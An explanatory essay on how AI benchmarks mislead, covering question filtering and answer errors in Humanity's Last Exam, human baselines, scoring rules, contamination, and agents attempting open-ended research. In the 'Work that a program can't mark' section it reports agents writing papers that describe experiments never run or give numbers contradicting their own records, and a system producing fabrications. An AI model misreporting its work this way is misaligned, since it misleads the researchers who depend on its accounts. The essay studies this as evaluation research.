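Phan and colleagues had several leading models try each question before it could go to human reviewers. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, since a model might guess. The team logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions stumped the models. The first published scores on the finished exam ranged from 2.7% to 13.4%, which the team described as low "partially by design".

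A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose contributors write 100 questions. A model always answers 60 of them correctly, gets 20 right half the time and never solves the other 20, so its average score is 70%. The designers let it try each question once and discard those it gets right:

| Type of question | Written | Kept | Right on a second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 60 | 0 | 0 |
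| Right half the time | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Never right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 5 |

The same model now scores 5 out of 30, or 17%. A second model with the same average but unrelated strengths would score about 70% on those 30 questions. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so a new model would score between 17% and 70%. It could still beat the first model by a wide margin without being any better overall.

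Phan and colleagues attributed the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers, and warned that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. Selecting hard questions is reasonable for a test that should last a few years, but the first score does not measure the distance between AI and human experts.

Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to easy questions in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 prompts chosen partly for "Shock Value", meaning that people would be surprised to see a leading model fail. One task is to count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The launch included $50,000 in prizes for people who find more tasks that the best models fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The resulting collection will be useful for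 finding weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

### Wrong answers get through the same filter

A filter like HLE's is also more likely to keep questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and the models solve 80% of the rest. All 5 faulty questions pass the filter, along with 19 sound ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%.

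Human reviewers could catch some of these, but HLE's reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later audited the chemistry and biology questions, which numbered 321 according to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025). The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. Research supported only about half, and about a fifth depended on interpretation.

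Some questions were also tricks. Metacelsus, in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, complained that the question writers had gone for "gotchas", such as asking which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms.

Phan and colleagues responded with their own audits and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers overall and 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rose to 25% under a procedure closer to FutureHouse's. Much of the difference between the two teams therefore came from how they counted disagreement. Phan and colleagues also ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting errors, and planned a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. More data largely settled this dispute,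 as it did when Epoch AI rechecked FrontierMath. If the 15.4% figure is about right, a model that knew everything might still score only around 85%.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original exam in its index of model ability with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original under "Legacy Evaluations". Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable because the questions differ.

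No audit can settle which kinds of work a test should cover. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose occupations by their share of the economy, as GDPval does. They would rather test fields where the best models are worth their price, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and they leave out government and real estate. The top score on their own benchmark, GDPx, was 12% at launch, which Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, present as the mark of "a true frontier-level benchmark", but a low score only shows that the tasks are hard for current models. Their choice of fields suits an investor who wants to know where AI will earn money first. It fits OpenAI's definition of AGI less well, because "most economically valuable work" includes a lot of work in the industries they left out.

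### Which people to compare with

Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks in their review compared models with a human baseline. When a benchmark lacks one, readers judge scores against a baseline they choose themselves. HLE covers so many specialist fields that no single person could do well on it. Someone who can read Biblical Hebrew, for example, probably knows little about hummingbird bones. A model that scored 13% may therefore have done better than almost any individual would, but far worse than the nearly 1,000 contributors would together.

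The recordings of human play that ARC Prize released settled what the "100%" in the ARC-AGI-3 launch announcement meant. More human attempts at long tasks would similarly reduce the uncertainty in METR's time horizons.

The recordings can't show whether AGI has to match a typical person or the best of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues specify a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter refers only to "humans". Someone who compares AI with a typical person will think it has passed many of these tests long before someone who expects it to match a specialist in every field does.

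### Credit for part of a task

All-or-nothing scoring can hide progress or reveal unreliability, depending on the purpose of the test. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer consistently over repeated tries and related prompts. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

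Kelly and colleagues argue that people who rely on a model need to know the lower figure. That makes sense for a model that reads invoices unsupervised, but less sense for one that suggests proofs, because one correct proof in a hundred may be enough if a computer can check them all.

Benchmark designers can fix an unhelpful scoring rule by publishing the results behind it. If readers can see which levels a model completed and in how many moves, they can calculate its score under any rule. That would end most arguments about ARC-AGI-3's squared efficiency, but not the one between Fourati and Hendrycks over how to combine scores for ten abilities. A system with superb mathematics and no long-term memory might count as halfway to AGI, but it is nowhere near if AGI requires every ability.

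### Harnesses and earlier exposure

ARC Prize now publishes two scores for many models, one for each harness. This ended the confusion over what GPT-6 Astra had done, though people still disagree about whether its saved reasoning counts as part of the model. The question hardly matters under OpenAI's economic definition, since an employer pays for the whole system, but it matters more to people who want to know what the model could do without help.

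Epoch AI's disclosures established which FrontierMath questions OpenAI had. Disclosure alone could not show whether OpenAI had benefited, so scores on withheld problems were more useful. Artificial Analysis has also moved toward withheld material, and tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of its index, a majority for the first time.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to judge than leaked answers. Someone who defines AGI by the paid work it can do has no reason to object to a model training on 50,000 artificial software bugs, as long as it can fix new ones. Someone who follows Chollet would find a high score less impressive after such practice, even if the test tasks stayed secret.

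### What the name promises

Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on "Humanity's Last Exam" would show expert-level performance on closed academic questions, but would not by itself indicate AGI or an ability to do research independently. Although the name suggests a final test of AI, they thought it might be the last academic exam that models need, but far from the last benchmark. When Nature published the paper in January 2026, the text used the abbreviation HLE instead of the full name.

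Changing a benchmark's name can also change the dispute about it, even when the test stays the same. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus had no "AGI" in its title in 2019. Once the name included "AGI", any high score raised the question of whether AGI had arrived, and ARC Prize has repeatedly had to say it hadn't. A name without "AGI" doesn't fully prevent this, since people also drew conclusions about AGI from METR's "time horizons".

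Many less famous benchmarks have the same difficulty. In Bean and colleagues' review, 78.2% of papers defined the ability being tested, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Reasoning" and "harmlessness" can mean many things, and readers can't tell from a leaderboard score which meaning the designers had in mind.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define precisely the ability they want to test, keep unrelated demands such as strict answer formats out of the score, choose a representative sample of tasks and explain the limits of any material they reuse. They should also check for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test measures the ability. At least 27% of the benchmarks in the review relied partly on whatever tasks were easy to obtain.

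Error analysis might have prevented the most trouble in these cases. Bean and colleagues advise designers to check whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested or for some other reason. With ARC-AGI-3, the official harness caused part of the trouble, but this became known only months after the launch.

### Work that a program can't mark

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a program can grade. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review, 81.3% checked at least some answers by exact matching, and 40.7% used only exact matching. Only 13% used any human ratings, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

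In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that this gives a misleading picture. They accept that AI has improved rapidly on verifiable tasks, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI could automate AI research use verifiable tasks.

Part of their evidence is an experiment that Kapoor helped run. 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature's publisher, explains the method, called shadow evaluation. The team took the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work, since they knew the problems better than a busy conference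 reviewer would.

Experts scored the AI system's two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and catching some of its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, and when a method failed, it narrowed its conclusions instead of going back, until little was left of them. Some other experts thought a stricter harness would have fixed part of this, and two papers by one system can't rule that out. OpenAI raised the same objection about ARC-AGI-3.

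*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found similar results in a larger test. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper, with a list of conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met every condition. This is another all-or-nothing rule, so a paper that missed one condition failed along with a paper that missed them all. The more damaging result is that 114 papers, or 84%, failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

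Agents seem to do worst when they have to judge for themselves whether an idea is worth pursuing, so the divide isn't simply between results that a program can check and results that it can't. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. A program can measure how much a technique improves a model, yet the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement in the paper. A computer can also check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could have told Alpöge and Claude in advance which approach would work.

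If that is right, automatically scored benchmarks will tend to make AI look more capable than it is at work that requires such judgement, especially as companies train their models on the same kind of task. Human grading avoids part of the problem, but it is slow and expensive, and graders disagree.

The claim that the gap is growing needs more support. Testing it would require giving successive models the same open-ended tasks, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to such a test so far, since people judge whole projects. AI still fails most of them, but the rise in the top score shows that it is improving.

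### Many imperfect tests

There is a good argument that benchmarks are still useful despite these problems. Their flaws differ, so they are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. Contamination might explain a rise on SWE-bench but not on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, and an automatic checker that passes flawed work can't explain a rise on projects that people judged. If scores rise on nearly all benchmarks for years, the simplest explanation is that the models have become more capable in general.

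Bean and colleagues note that combining several measures can be useful when no single one is adequate. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* tries to extract underlying abilities from many noisy scores. It finds that the usual statistical method tends to conflate a model's size with its ability, and that modelling size and measurement error separately works better. Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index in October 2026 to track models on one continuous scale.

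How far this works depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose each test's score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of n tests then has an error of

10 × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

where r is the correlation between the errors of any two tests. With 16 tests and no correlation, the error falls to 2.5 points. If r is 0.25, it is about 5.4 points, and even with infinitely many tests it never falls below 5.

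Most benchmarks rely on tasks that are easy to check, so they share at least one source of error. If that error were constant, it would cancel out in a comparison of this year's models with last year's. But if companies train more heavily on checkable tasks each year, the error grows and accounts for some of the apparent progress.

The choice of tests also affects how far apart models score. When Artificial Analysis changed its index, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The open models may have been better prepared for the old public tests, or the new tests may require more of the skills they lack. Steady gains across many benchmarks are therefore strong evidence that AI has improved broadly on checkable work, but weaker evidence of how fast it has improved or how well it does at anything else.
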